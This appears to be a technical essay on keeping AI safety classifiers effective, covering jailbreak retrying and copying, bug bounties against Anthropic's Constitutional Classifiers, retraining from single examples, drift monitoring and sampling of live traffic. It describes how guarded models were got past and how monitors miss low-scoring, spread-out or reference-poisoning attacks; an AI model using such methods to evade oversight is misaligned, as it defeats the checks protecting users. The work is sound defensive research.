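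People are usually said to reword blocked requests and copy ones that succeed, and chat logs partly support this. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) followed users in WildChat who asked ChatGPT for stories. After a refusal, users repeated the same text in 17% of their next prompts on sensitive subjects, compared with 8% after an answer. For the average user, about 36% of these repeats escaped refusal. Among people who tried repeating a prompt both in the same conversation and in a new one, repeats worked 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% in a new one.

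*RAW* (2026), which also uses real logs, describes a user who sent the same DAN prompt twice, abandoned the conversation in which the assistant refused, and continued the one in which it answered. In the subset containing that example, 455 of 739 matched pairs of prompts were almost identical, which means many people who retry rely on chance rather than on rewording the prompt.

The refusals in both studies came from the assistants, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. An input classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so resending it should not help, but a classifier that also reads the response has a new response to score each time. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, five attempts give a 41% chance that at least one does. An operator should therefore also count misses per user, because a miss rate per request understates how often a persistent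 user succeeds.

Copied jailbreaks also appear in the logs. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, 83% of first jailbreak prompts came at the start of a series of related requests rather than after a refusal, so most of these users apparently already had a jailbreak when they began. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that single prompts went viral during 2023 and came to dominate the jailbreaks in daily samples.

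When people copy a new jailbreak, the miss rate can rise sharply even if the classifier treats each jailbreak as before. Suppose 1,000 people a day send a harmful request. Of these, 900 use an old jailbreak that the classifier misses 5% of the time, and 100 use a new one that it misses 80% of the time. The classifier lets through 45 + 80 = 125 requests. If 400 of the people using the old jailbreak switch to the new one, it lets through 25 + 400 = 425, and the overall miss rate rises from 12.5% to 42.5%. Correct flags fall from 875 to 575, so attacks would appear on a dashboard to have declined.

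Traffic also changes when some people give up on jailbreaking, because those who continue are more likely to be persistent or to have a jailbreak that works.

### Where to get attacks

Flagged traffic is the easiest source of new attacks, but it contains the ones the classifier already catches. A developer has to search more widely to find the others.

Internal testers know how the system works and can start before launch. Language models can extend their work. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it to write new attacks, some of them long or spread over several turns. This produces many examples with little effort, but they all start from techniques that someone had already described.

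Public forums show what ordinary users are likely to copy. Gasmi and colleagues collected posts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X, discarded those without relevant keywords, and used a language model to judge the rest. A developer also has to test each prompt on the current system, because a popular post may describe a jailbreak that no longer works or never worked on this model. For the same reason, prompts from old posts are worth rerunning after each update to the assistant.

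Hobbyists are another source of red-team data. PsyPost describes interviews with people who jailbreak chatbots for fun, most of them out of curiosity or ethical concern. Many thought it was a public good to find weaknesses before criminals do, so a simple way to report jailbreaks may bring in attacks that people would otherwise post on Discord first.

Incident reports are rarer but more valuable, because they show how someone with a harmful purpose used a jailbreak that worked. An operator can look for incidents without waiting for a victim or journalist to report one. Anthropic suggests closely investigating users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, since a long series of blocked requests may end in one that passed.

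### Bug bounties and a public challenge

Anthropic used HackerOne, a bug bounty company, to offer outsiders rewards for finding flaws in the first *Constitutional Classifiers* prototype. Of 800 applicants, 405 were invited and about 183 actively participated. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that would make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The top reward for a single report was $15,000.

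Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions. Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

That result came from a classifier that would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The researchers later built a version that enforced the same rules and refused about 1.7%, but the bounty hunters never attacked it. Their 4,720 hours of attacks therefore provide little evidence about a system that a company could run.

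The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifier. Some reworded a question until it was almost harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this error. A bounty on the complete product can uncover such errors, which a test of the classifier alone would miss.

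Willison objected that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, and an attacker can combine several partial jailbreaks. But even when the researchers pooled each participant's reports, nobody got more than six answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Focusing on universal jailbreaks is reasonable for judging the risk of a weapon, but Willison has the better argument when it comes to training data, because a partial jailbreak is still an example of something the classifier missed.

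In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to jailbreak its system into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and made more than 300,000 attempts. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal. The four shared $55,000.

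The challenge helped attackers by giving them immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. It also helped them that Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although on a live service it could have updated them after the first success. The challenge therefore measures how long one fixed version lasts against many motivated people better than it measures how long a maintained service would last.

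Cunningham and colleagues later ran bounties on four systems. They counted an attack as high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
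| Probe, then exchange classifier (production) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

The newer systems look better, but the counts are small. If the production system were no more robust than the oldest one, and attempts were independent, testers would have found at most one high-risk attack about 12% of the time. Testers build on their earlier attempts, so the comparison is even less certain. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some of the bounties.

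According to a footnote, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. This is more informative than the system's rate. A bounty that finds no jailbreak shows only that its participants could not find one with the skills and rewards they had, in the time they spent.

### From one example to a thousand

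A developer may have only one example of a new jailbreak. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection one example can provide. They used six published jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with Llama Guard 2 as its input classifier.

For each strategy, the researchers gave one successful attack to another language model. That model summarised how the attack worked and then wrote a new one with the same strategy but a different harmful subject. They repeated this 1,000 times per strategy. They then retrained the guard on the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, and reset its threshold so that it would refuse as often as before.

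The retrained guard reduced the success rate of further attacks by 99.6% on average when they used the same strategy in the same form, and by 93.6% when they used a modified form. Much of this reduction came from the generated variants. About 12% of attacks still succeeded against a guard trained only on copies of the original examples, compared with 1.3% when the training data also included the variants.

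They also had a language model write search patterns that matched the text of known attacks. With only one example per strategy, these patterns cut the attack success rate more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse than the retrained guard on modified attacks. An operator could use such patterns for a day or two while testing a retrained classifier.

All the modified attacks used the same six strategies, with changes such as a different encoding or added misspellings. The 93.6% therefore measures protection only against new versions of known attacks, since the experiment did not test a seventh strategy. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method might design attacks to exploit it.

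The experiment assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact, which is often the hardest part on a live service. It also gives only a rough idea of how often harmless users would be refused. WildChat's publishers filtered out inappropriate content, so its prompts include few of the sensitive but permitted requests that a retrained guard is most likely to flag. The researchers also used WildChat both to train the guard and to measure refusals, and they acknowledge that this probably lowered the refusal rate.

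Responding after the first successful jailbreak makes sense only if that jailbreak does limited damage. Peng and colleagues expect the approach to work best when someone misusing the model needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to act. If a single answer could cause serious harm, the protection has to work before anyone has seen an example of the attack.

### Labels and harmless look-alikes

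Developers need to check generated attacks before adding them to the training set. In one failure that Peng and colleagues published, the model was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions but instead wrote a request for a neighbourhood alarm made from household items. If a developer labels that text as an attack, the classifier learns to flag emergency planning.

The source of a text is not a reliable label either. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) drew on conversations from red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference and from a site that encouraged people to share their "wildest" chats. The researchers read a sample and found that in most conversations, people were not attempting jailbreaks but asking general-knowledge questions or finding out what the system could do. Labelling every conversation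 from these sources as an attack would repeat the mistake made with the self-harm detector, whose labels came from the names of two forums.

It helps to label three things separately: whether the prompt uses an evasion technique, whether the underlying request breaks the policy, and whether the response gives real help with it. The first seems easy to judge. In a study by Shen and colleagues, three people each labelled 400 prompts as jailbreaks or regular prompts and agreed almost perfectly. The third is harder. In Anthropic's public challenge, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. If a labelling model refuses the most alarming items, the training data will lack the examples that matter most.

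A jailbreak may also produce an answer that breaks the policy but is too poor to use. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, first in ordinary form and then with each of two jailbreaks applied. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32% with the other. Such answers still belong in the training data, because the next attacker may find a version of the jailbreak that harms the model's reasoning less, but a subject expert should judge how dangerous they are.

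Harmless look-alikes are permitted requests that share an attack's subject or form. Without them in its training data, a classifier can learn to treat any mention of a nerve agent, or any role-play, as an attack. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary role-playing and game prompts, so a classifier that blocks DAN and similar jailbreaks needs to be trained on many examples of harmless fiction.

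Anthropic's method produces harmless examples that resemble attacks, as well as the attacks themselves, because its constitution covers permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers on both kinds of subject, and a filter removes any accidental refusals. The researchers then translate the texts, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They do this to harmless examples as well as harmful ones, since the classifier could otherwise learn to treat any encoded or oddly phrased text as dangerous.

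Several changes, including a longer list of permitted subjects, brought refusals down from the prototype's 44%. A later version, built to block only chemical-weapons content, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It also reduced the success rate of attacks using techniques absent from its training data, which fell from 86% to less than 5%. The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, where harmless requests most resemble forbidden ones. An operator should therefore measure false positives on these similar but harmless requests separately.

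### A test set newer than the training data

A random split of red-team data is even less informative than a random split of news comments, because so many attacks are copies of one another. If 40 versions of DAN are divided between the training and test sets, the test mostly measures whether the classifier has memorized DAN.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose work they had never used for training. That keeps one tester's habits from appearing in both the training and test data. It doesn't make the test attacks newer, though, and a tester in each group may have copied the same post.

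Splitting by date requires records that many collections lack. For each attack, the developer should note:

- when and where anyone first saw it, in any wording
- who wrote it, or which model generated it and from what example
- which versions of the assistant and the classifier faced it, and what each did
- its labels, and the version of the policy that reviewers applied.

The developer next groups near-copies, much as Shen and colleagues did, and then groups texts that use the same technique in different words. The developer picks a cut-off date and trains only on attacks first seen before it. The test set has three parts, each of which needs its own miss rate: techniques that first appeared after the cut-off, new wordings of older techniques, and a selection of old attacks to check that the classifier still catches them.

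A generated variant should keep the date of its original. If a model writes 1,000 attacks in October from an example found in May, those attacks test the classifier on a technique from May. The same applies when a model writes attacks from a description of a known technique.

A correct date of discovery can still mislead, because people may have been using the jailbreak before then. The jailbreak that stayed on Discord for more than three months, for example, would have looked new when it reached a public website. Some "new" test attacks may therefore resemble unlabelled items already in the training data. Searching the older data for near-copies will find the obvious cases.

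The number of techniques in the test set matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose a set has 200 attacks, 20 for each of ten new techniques, and the classifier catches every attack from nine techniques and none from the tenth. Its miss rate is 10%, but missing one more technique would have raised it to 20%. With only ten techniques, the developer cannot confidently distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 20% one, however many prompts there are for each technique.

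The choice of forbidden questions affects the result too. Anthropic's first bounty received only four reports of an answer to the hardest question, but more than 30 for the easiest. A developer comparing attacks between quarters should use the same questions in both, or a change in the questions may look like a change in the classifier. Once the developer has trained the classifier on the attacks it missed, those attacks no longer test it on anything new, so the developer has to keep collecting more.

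### Testers and real attackers

Red-team data overrepresents inventive people. Bounty hunters and hobbyists look for attacks nobody has tried, while many users in chat logs paste a known prompt and send it again if it fails. The miss rate on a red-team set is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate on live traffic.

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of copied jailbreaks and 40% of original ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, it misses 21% of attacks. In live traffic where 95% of attacks are copies, it misses 3.9%. The operator can correct the test-set figure by weighting each technique by its share of real attacks, which requires labels from production traffic. The average miss rate is not always the most important measure, however. In this example, original attacks are 5% of the total but cause just over half of the misses, and the people capable of writing them may also be the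 most capable of using the answers.

Testers can also be less dangerous than real attackers. They work on questions that someone else chose, and in Anthropic's bounty they could collect their reward for an answer half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve an attack that already qualified. A criminal group with a specific goal may persist for longer. The experts who broke Anthropic's third system with automated tools probably resemble such a group more than the bounty hunters did.

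Results on any fixed set of attacks also overstate how well a classifier will withstand people who adapt to it.

New techniques may require a different classifier, not just more data. Anthropic's move to an exchange classifier is one example, since more data would have helped little with answers that looked harmless without the prompt. When a new attack gets through, the developer can show a reviewer exactly the text the classifier received. If the reviewer can't spot the attack either, the classifier needs more context before it is trained further.

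## Detecting drift before labels arrive

Until labels for live traffic arrive, an operator can watch four signals: the share of items the classifier flags (the block rate), the distribution of its scores, the distribution of its embeddings, and an estimate of how often its verdicts are wrong. A change in any of them is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the classifier is missing more harmful items.

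| Signal | What the operator needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | A count of verdicts | Attacks that pass, and errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Score distribution | Every score, and a reference period | Attacks that score like harmless text, and rare attacks |
| Embedding distribution | Access to the classifier's internals | Rare attacks, and whether a change does any harm |
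| Estimated errors | Access to internals, and labelled examples from an earlier period | Errors unlike those in the labelled examples |

None of the four responds to concept shift, such as a rewritten policy, because they depend only on the items and the classifier.

### A flat block rate with more misses

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older posts from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. The share of comments it flagged fell by 0.1 percentage points compared with the earlier period, and its average score hardly changed. But the share of all comments that were toxic and not flagged rose by 1.2 percentage points.

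An increase in toxic comments cannot explain this by itself, because the classifier would then have flagged more comments too. If toxic comments were equally common in both periods, false flags must have risen by about 1.1 points, almost exactly offsetting the drop in correct flags.

The change was concentrated in one kind of harm. Comments attacking people for their identity rose by 3.3 percentage points, while a general measure of change in the text stayed far below its alarm level. However, Xin and colleagues used human labels to count both the identity attacks and the misses. Without labels, an operator could only approximate these counts, for example with a second model that sorts traffic by subject.

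The general text measure also had a very loose alarm threshold. It did not trigger even when the researchers trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The classifier missed 29% of the toxic items in DynaHate, more than on its original data, and its block rate was also much higher.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

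Scores contain more information than verdicts, since they can move without crossing the threshold. A common way to compare two sets of scores is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. Let F(x) be the share of items that score x or less. Then

$$D = \sup_x |F_{\text{window}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)|$$

where the window holds recent items, the reference holds items from a period the operator trusts, and "sup" means the largest gap at any score. If 90% of reference items score below 0.2 but only 70% of recent items do, D is at least 0.2.

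Leong tested a monitor that recalculates D after every item, using the latest 100 or 200 scores and a fixed reference of the same size. It raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. To set this threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those maxima. Using the maxima accounts for repeated checking, which an ordinary significance test does not. An operator who ran a 5% test on fresh data every hour would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day.

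Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts of one other kind: reworded harmful prompts, prompts in mixed languages, long multi-turn texts, public jailbreaks, or prompts with machine-optimised endings. Testing these five kinds with four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 random seeds took 800 runs. In 694 of them (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching harmless stream. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs, so the 106 failures were false alarms rather than missed changes.

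The average delay was 39.7 items with a window of 100. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from about 24 items for a small classifier on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on mixed-language text. An operator who changes classifiers should measure the delay again.

Leong cautions that the new texts were mostly harmful while the reference was harmless. Even a perfect classifier would have triggered the alarm, because its scores would have jumped when the harmful texts began. The 86.8% therefore measures how well the monitor detects a sudden change in the mix of traffic, and does not show that it can detect a loss of accuracy. The long texts are an even weaker test because the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 long texts the classifier received only harmless padding.

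A score monitor is least useful against attacks that the classifier misses. In a small additional test, Leong used 22 attacks that one classifier had scored as harmless. A monitor of that classifier's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs because they scored much like the harmless reference.

### Calibrating the alarm

In the main experiment, between 2.0% and 9.5% of the harmless 500-prompt streams triggered a false alarm, depending on the classifier. A service with a million requests a day handles 2,000 streams of that length, so at those rates it would get 40 to 190 false alarms a day.

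Leong built a harmless mixture of safety-dataset prompts, assistant conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats. On this more varied traffic, the false-alarm rate of one of the small classifiers rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The paper calls this mixture "production traffic", but it came from datasets rather than a live service. The study also removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. A real service cannot remove its false positives this way, so its scores may vary more. An operator should set the threshold using at least a full week of the service's own traffic, because weekday and weekend use differ.

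A larger set of reference scores also helps the monitor detect drift. In one test, reworded harmful prompts gradually rose to 30% of the stream. With 100 reference scores, the monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams. With 500, it detected the change in all 10, because the larger set had less random variation, which allowed a lower threshold (0.187 instead of 0.292).

Another option is CUSUM, a running total of small deviations that grows when scores stay slightly too high. In Leong's simulation, it detected harmful prompts at 4% of traffic after about 930 items, while the KS monitor detected them only at 20%. CUSUM raised a false alarm on almost every stream in one run on the varied mixture, but in another run its false-alarm rate barely changed. Leong did not resolve the difference, so an operator would need to test CUSUM on replayed traffic before relying on it.

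### Why rare attacks barely move the scores

Suppose a new attack makes up a share e of traffic and everything else stays the same. If G is the distribution of the attack's scores, then

$$F_{\text{new}} = (1-e)F_{\text{old}} + eG$$

$$|F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}}| = e\,|G - F_{\text{old}}| \le e$$

The underlying value of D can therefore move by at most e. It moves that far only if the attack's scores are completely separate from the rest, and it moves much less if the attack scores like harmless text.

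When the operator knows the reference distribution exactly, a 5% KS test on n independent items has a critical value of about 1.36/√n. Setting this equal to e gives n = (1.36/e)².

| Attack's share of traffic | Items needed | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 185 | about 18 |
| 1% | 18,500 | 185 |
| 0.1% | 1.85 million | 1,850 |
| 0.01% | 185 million | 18,500 |

These figures are optimistic. If the operator has to estimate the reference from a sample of the same size, each of the two samples needs twice as many items. Requests from the same user also tend to resemble one another, so a million requests provide less evidence than a million independent ones.

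A large service could still collect 1.85 million items in two days. The bigger problem is that a test sensitive enough to detect a 0.1% attack will also detect many harmless changes. In Anthropic's data, for example, the personal share of Claude's conversations is about 15 percentage points higher at weekends. If the score distributions for personal and other conversations differ by a D of 0.05, the weekend increase moves the overall D by about 0.0075, or 7.5 times as much as the attack could.

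Counting items in a narrow range of scores can detect some rare attacks much sooner. Suppose 0.2% of normal traffic scores just below the flagging threshold, and a new attack adds another 0.1% there. In 20,000 items, the expected count rises from 40 to 60, an increase of about three standard deviations. The same calculation applies to the block rate when the classifier catches the attack. Neither measure helps with attacks that the classifier scores far below the threshold.

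### What embeddings add

An embedding can change even if the score does not, for example when users start sending harmless legal documents instead of harmless recipes. Leong compared embeddings with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If k(a, b) measures how similar two embeddings are, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where x and x′ are recent items, y and y′ are reference items, and the bars denote averages. The result is near zero when recent items resemble reference items as much as they resemble each other.

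MMD detected the change in the first window examined in all 120 streams. But those windows contained only new texts, which made the change easier to detect than if a few new texts had been mixed with many old ones. MMD gave false alarms in 0% to 10% of harmless windows, depending on the classifier, but there were only 30 such windows per classifier.

Rare attacks are hard to detect with embeddings too, because an attack that makes up a fraction e of traffic moves the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) by only e times the distance between the attack and ordinary traffic. Embeddings are more useful for detecting a new document type or product format. A probe that reads the assistant's activations also needs a new reference sample after each update to the assistant.

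### Estimating the classifier's own errors

Sandoval and Topcu try to estimate the classifier's mistakes more directly. They train two small probes on its internal state, using earlier items labelled under the operator's policy. One probe estimates the chance that an item the classifier passed should have been blocked, and the other estimates the chance that a blocked item should have been passed. They use separate probes because the signs of a miss may differ from those of a false positive.

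If the probes' probabilities are accurate for current traffic, their average over passed items estimates the share of passed items that are harmful. For example, if the probabilities for four passed items are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.35, the average is 0.10, even though the classifier labeled all four safe. But drift can make the probabilities inaccurate, so an operator should not report this average as a measured error rate after an alarm.

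The monitor counts the verdicts whose estimated chance of being correct is below 95%, and those for which it is below 50%. It keeps separate counts for passed and blocked items. A sequential test accumulates evidence that any of the four counts has risen above its normal rate.

To test the monitor, Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten campaigns against Llama Guard 3. Each campaign consisted of items from one harm category, such as fraud or disinformation, that they had left out of the probes' training data. After 2,000 ordinary items, the campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The monitor detected all ten campaigns in each of ten runs. The median campaign share at the first alarm was 11.5%, and the medians for individual categories ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%.

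At that median, the alarm came about 7,300 items after the campaign began, when roughly 420 campaign items had arrived. On clean traffic, 14 of 90 runs produced a false alarm. The researchers had allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 30%, which may be too high for a team that has to investigate each alarm.

A KS monitor on the classifier's scores did almost as well. It also detected every campaign, at a median share of 13.4%, and had no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. An operator without access to the classifier's internals could therefore start by monitoring the scores. An operator with that access can also retrain the probes to correct the classifier's verdicts.

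### Why 11.5% is a high share

In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 harmful requests among a million a day, an attack at 11.5% of traffic would mean 115,000 requests a day. The simulated campaigns resemble a surge of abuse or a new product that attracts one kind of misuse. They provide little evidence about detecting a few dozen people seeking help with a weapon.

The test's design partly explains the high share. The campaigns grew quickly, so their share kept rising before the monitor raised an alarm, and a slower campaign might have triggered one at a lower share. But the monitor's normal rates came from only 2,000 items. If 6% of ordinary verdicts fall into one of its counts, the standard error of that rate is about 0.5 percentage points, while an attack at 0.1% of traffic can raise the rate by at most 0.1 points. Reducing the standard error to a third of that 0.1-point rise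 would take about 500,000 reference items.

Clean traffic also varies. Sandoval and Topcu tested another monitor that counted low-confidence verdicts, and it raised a false alarm in all 90 clean runs. Low-confidence verdicts made up 6.1% of the traffic used to set the monitor's threshold and 7.3% of later clean traffic. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is 12 times the largest increase that an attack making up 0.1% of traffic could cause.

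A harm category missing from the training data is also easier to detect than an adaptive attacker. The campaign texts came from an existing dataset, and nobody rewrote them in response to the classifier's verdicts. Llama Guard 3 caught many of the harmful ones. A real attacker would adapt, and could spread requests over weeks or hide them among harmless ones. An attack that changes the classifier's internal state enough to get a safe verdict may also fool a probe that reads the same state. The experiment did not test this, so its perfect detection rate should not be taken as a rate for jailbreaks.

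### Repairs after an alarm

Sandoval and Topcu also tested whether an alarm could lead to a quick repair. After each of 100 simulated drift episodes, they labelled 300 items, retrained the probes and tested them on another 300. They accepted the update if the share of harmful items caught and the false-positive rate were each no more than five percentage points worse than before the drift. Otherwise they added training labels 300 at a time, up to 1,200.

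This process produced an acceptable update in 79 episodes. The median number of labels used across all episodes was 600, including the test items. The update caught more harmful items than the old probes in only 44 of the 79 episodes, the same number in 27, and fewer in eight. Many of the episodes counted as repairs were therefore cases in which performance was already within the tolerance. The measured share of harmful items caught had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the tolerance.

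The researchers knew each campaign's share and sampled items for labeling at that share. At 11.5%, a batch of 300 contains about 35 campaign items. At 0.1%, it would usually contain none, and the operator would have to look for examples another way.

### Alarms by group and product

A rare attack is much easier to detect if it is concentrated in one part of the traffic. Suppose an attack makes up 0.1% of all requests but occurs only in a product that handles 2% of them. It then makes up 5% of that product's traffic. In the best case for the KS test, the number of items needed falls from 1.85 million to about 740. If the product receives 20,000 requests a day, collecting them takes less than an hour.

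Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 50 independent groups, each tested at the 5% level, at least one false alarm would occur in 92% of rounds. Testing each group at the 0.1% level reduces this to about 5%. The critical value rises to 1.95/√n, so the product in the example needs about 1,500 items, or less than two hours of traffic.

Operators can start by grouping traffic by product, language and input length, because each can change a classifier's error rates without much effect on the average. They should also separate prompts, responses, tool outputs and agent actions if the same classifier judges more than one of them. Very small groups need longer time windows or pooling. Grouping does not help if attackers spread their requests evenly across groups, and an attacker who knows the grouping may choose the busiest product, where their requests stand out less.

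Within each group that is large enough, the operator can set alarms for:

- a rise or fall in the block rate. A fall can mean that a new attack is passing, but also that an old one has stopped.

- a rise in the number of items scoring just below the threshold.

- a change in the score distribution, compared with the same hours and days of the week in the reference period.

- a change in the embeddings, with a less urgent alarm, since many such changes are harmless.

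- a rise in the estimated errors among passed items or blocked items, if the operator has trained probes for them.

Each language's share of traffic also needs an alarm, because overall error rates can rise when a language in which the classifier makes more errors takes up more of the traffic, even if the scores within every language stay the same.

A separate alarm should use a fixed set of test items that the operator sends through the live system every day. If their scores change, the cause is the classifier, the assistant or the software around them, because the items have not changed. This would catch a supplier's unannounced update, like those that changed Perspective's scores for the same sentences.

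### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm should start an investigation, not an automatic change to the classifier. The person on duty should first check the fixed test items, recent releases and the calendar, then find which group changed and read some of its new items. A software fault or a new document format may be obvious within minutes.

If the cause remains unclear, reviewers should label a fresh sample from the affected group, including items the classifier passed. More misses may justify temporarily restricting one product while the team prepares a fix, and more false positives may call for a different threshold. If the error rates have not changed, the team can record the drift as harmless.

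Attackers could also exploit automatic changes by sending large amounts of strange but harmless text until the system raised its threshold, or by slowly adding attacks to the traffic that the monitor treats as normal. Leong recommends updating the reference over time for long-running services, which would reduce false alarms from harmless drift but could also hide an attack that grows slowly. Operators can keep the original reference as well and compare traffic with both.

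Sandoval and Topcu saw a related problem when they ran several campaigns in succession. After each accepted repair, they added that campaign's traffic to the reference. In two of the five sequences, the reference eventually contained 43% and 54% attack material, and the next campaign never triggered an alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any items, so they could not tell whether those campaigns had done harm. An operator therefore needs to label some of the traffic the classifier passed on a regular schedule, even when no monitor raises an alarm.

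## Sampling and labelling production traffic

Operators label live traffic to measure how often the classifier is wrong and to find training examples for the next version. Measurement requires a sample in which the operator knows every item's chance of selection. Training benefits most from harmful items and borderline cases, however the operator finds them, and a sample drawn evenly from all traffic may contain almost none of these. An error rate calculated from a sample chosen only for training will be wrong, often by a factor of ten or more.

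### Finding 200 harmful requests in a million

In the earlier one-day example, the drifted classifier passed about a million requests, of which 200 were harmful. If reviewers label a uniform random sample of 10,000 passed requests each day, they will find about two harmful ones on average. They will find none on about one day in seven, and four or more on about one day in seven. The estimated daily number of harmful passed requests can therefore vary from zero to 400 or more, even if the true number stays at 200.

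For rare items, the relative standard error of such an estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number found. A relative standard error of 25% therefore requires finding 16 harmful requests, which takes about 80,000 labels. At a minute per label, one reviewer would need 167 working days.

The classifier's own scores can reduce the work. Suppose that the top-scoring 1% of passed requests contains 150 of the 200 harmful ones. Labelling 2,000 requests from that group would find about 30. To estimate the total, the operator divides the traffic into groups, called strata, samples at random within each, and adds up the results:

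$$\hat{T} = \sum_h N_h \frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Here N is the number of requests in a stratum, n is the number labelled and k is the number of those that were harmful. For the top-scoring stratum, the estimated number of harmful requests is 10,000 × 30/2,000 = 150.

| | Top-scoring 1% | Other 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Passed requests | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Harmful requests among them | 150 | 50 |
| Requests labelled | 2,000 | 8,000 |
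| Harmful requests found, on average | 30 | 0.4 |
| Requests represented by each labelled one | 5 | 124 |

With these 10,000 labels, the relative standard error is about 41%, compared with 71% for a uniform sample of the same size. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the lower 99%, where reviewers usually find nothing and occasionally find one request that adds 124 to the estimate. Reducing the error to 25% would take about 28,000 labels in total, roughly a third of what a uniform sample would need. Alternatively, the operator can average seven daily samples of 10,000, which gives a relative standard error of about 16% for the week.

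Calculating a miss rate also requires an estimate of how many harmful requests the classifier caught, so reviewers need to label a sample of the flagged requests. Wei (2023) found in a simulation that stratified sampling with trained classifiers estimated recall (one minus the miss rate) efficiently, and applied the method to part of Reddit.

### Why low-scoring requests need labels too

Reviewers usually find almost nothing in the 8,000 requests sampled from the lower stratum, but labelling them can reveal changes that don't appear in the top-scoring stratum. Suppose a new jailbreak adds 300 harmful requests a day, all with very low scores. The top-scoring stratum would look the same as before, so an operator who sampled only there would keep estimating 150 missed requests a day while the true number rose from 200 to 500. In the lower stratum, reviewers would find about 20 harmful requests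 a week instead of three. The low-compute classifiers that Majhi and colleagues tested made this kind of error, giving very low scores to harmful requests.

Finding no harmful requests in a sample from the lower stratum is weak evidence of safety. If reviewers label 8,000 requests there and none is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/8,000, which corresponds to roughly 370 harmful requests a day.

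An operator can also vary the chance of selection smoothly instead of using strata. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Each post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and a small constant keeps that chance above zero for every post that anyone saw. The system divides each sampled post's contribution to the prevalence estimate by its chance of selection, which removes the bias towards risky posts. In production, sampling this way raised the share of violating posts in the sample 6- to 11-fold, depending on the policy.

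If the risk model deteriorates, the estimates become less precise but stay unbiased. Whenever Pinterest updates that model, it calculates the estimates with both the old and new scores and checks that they agree. If an operator instead labels only the 2,000 highest-scoring items, all other items have no chance of selection, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

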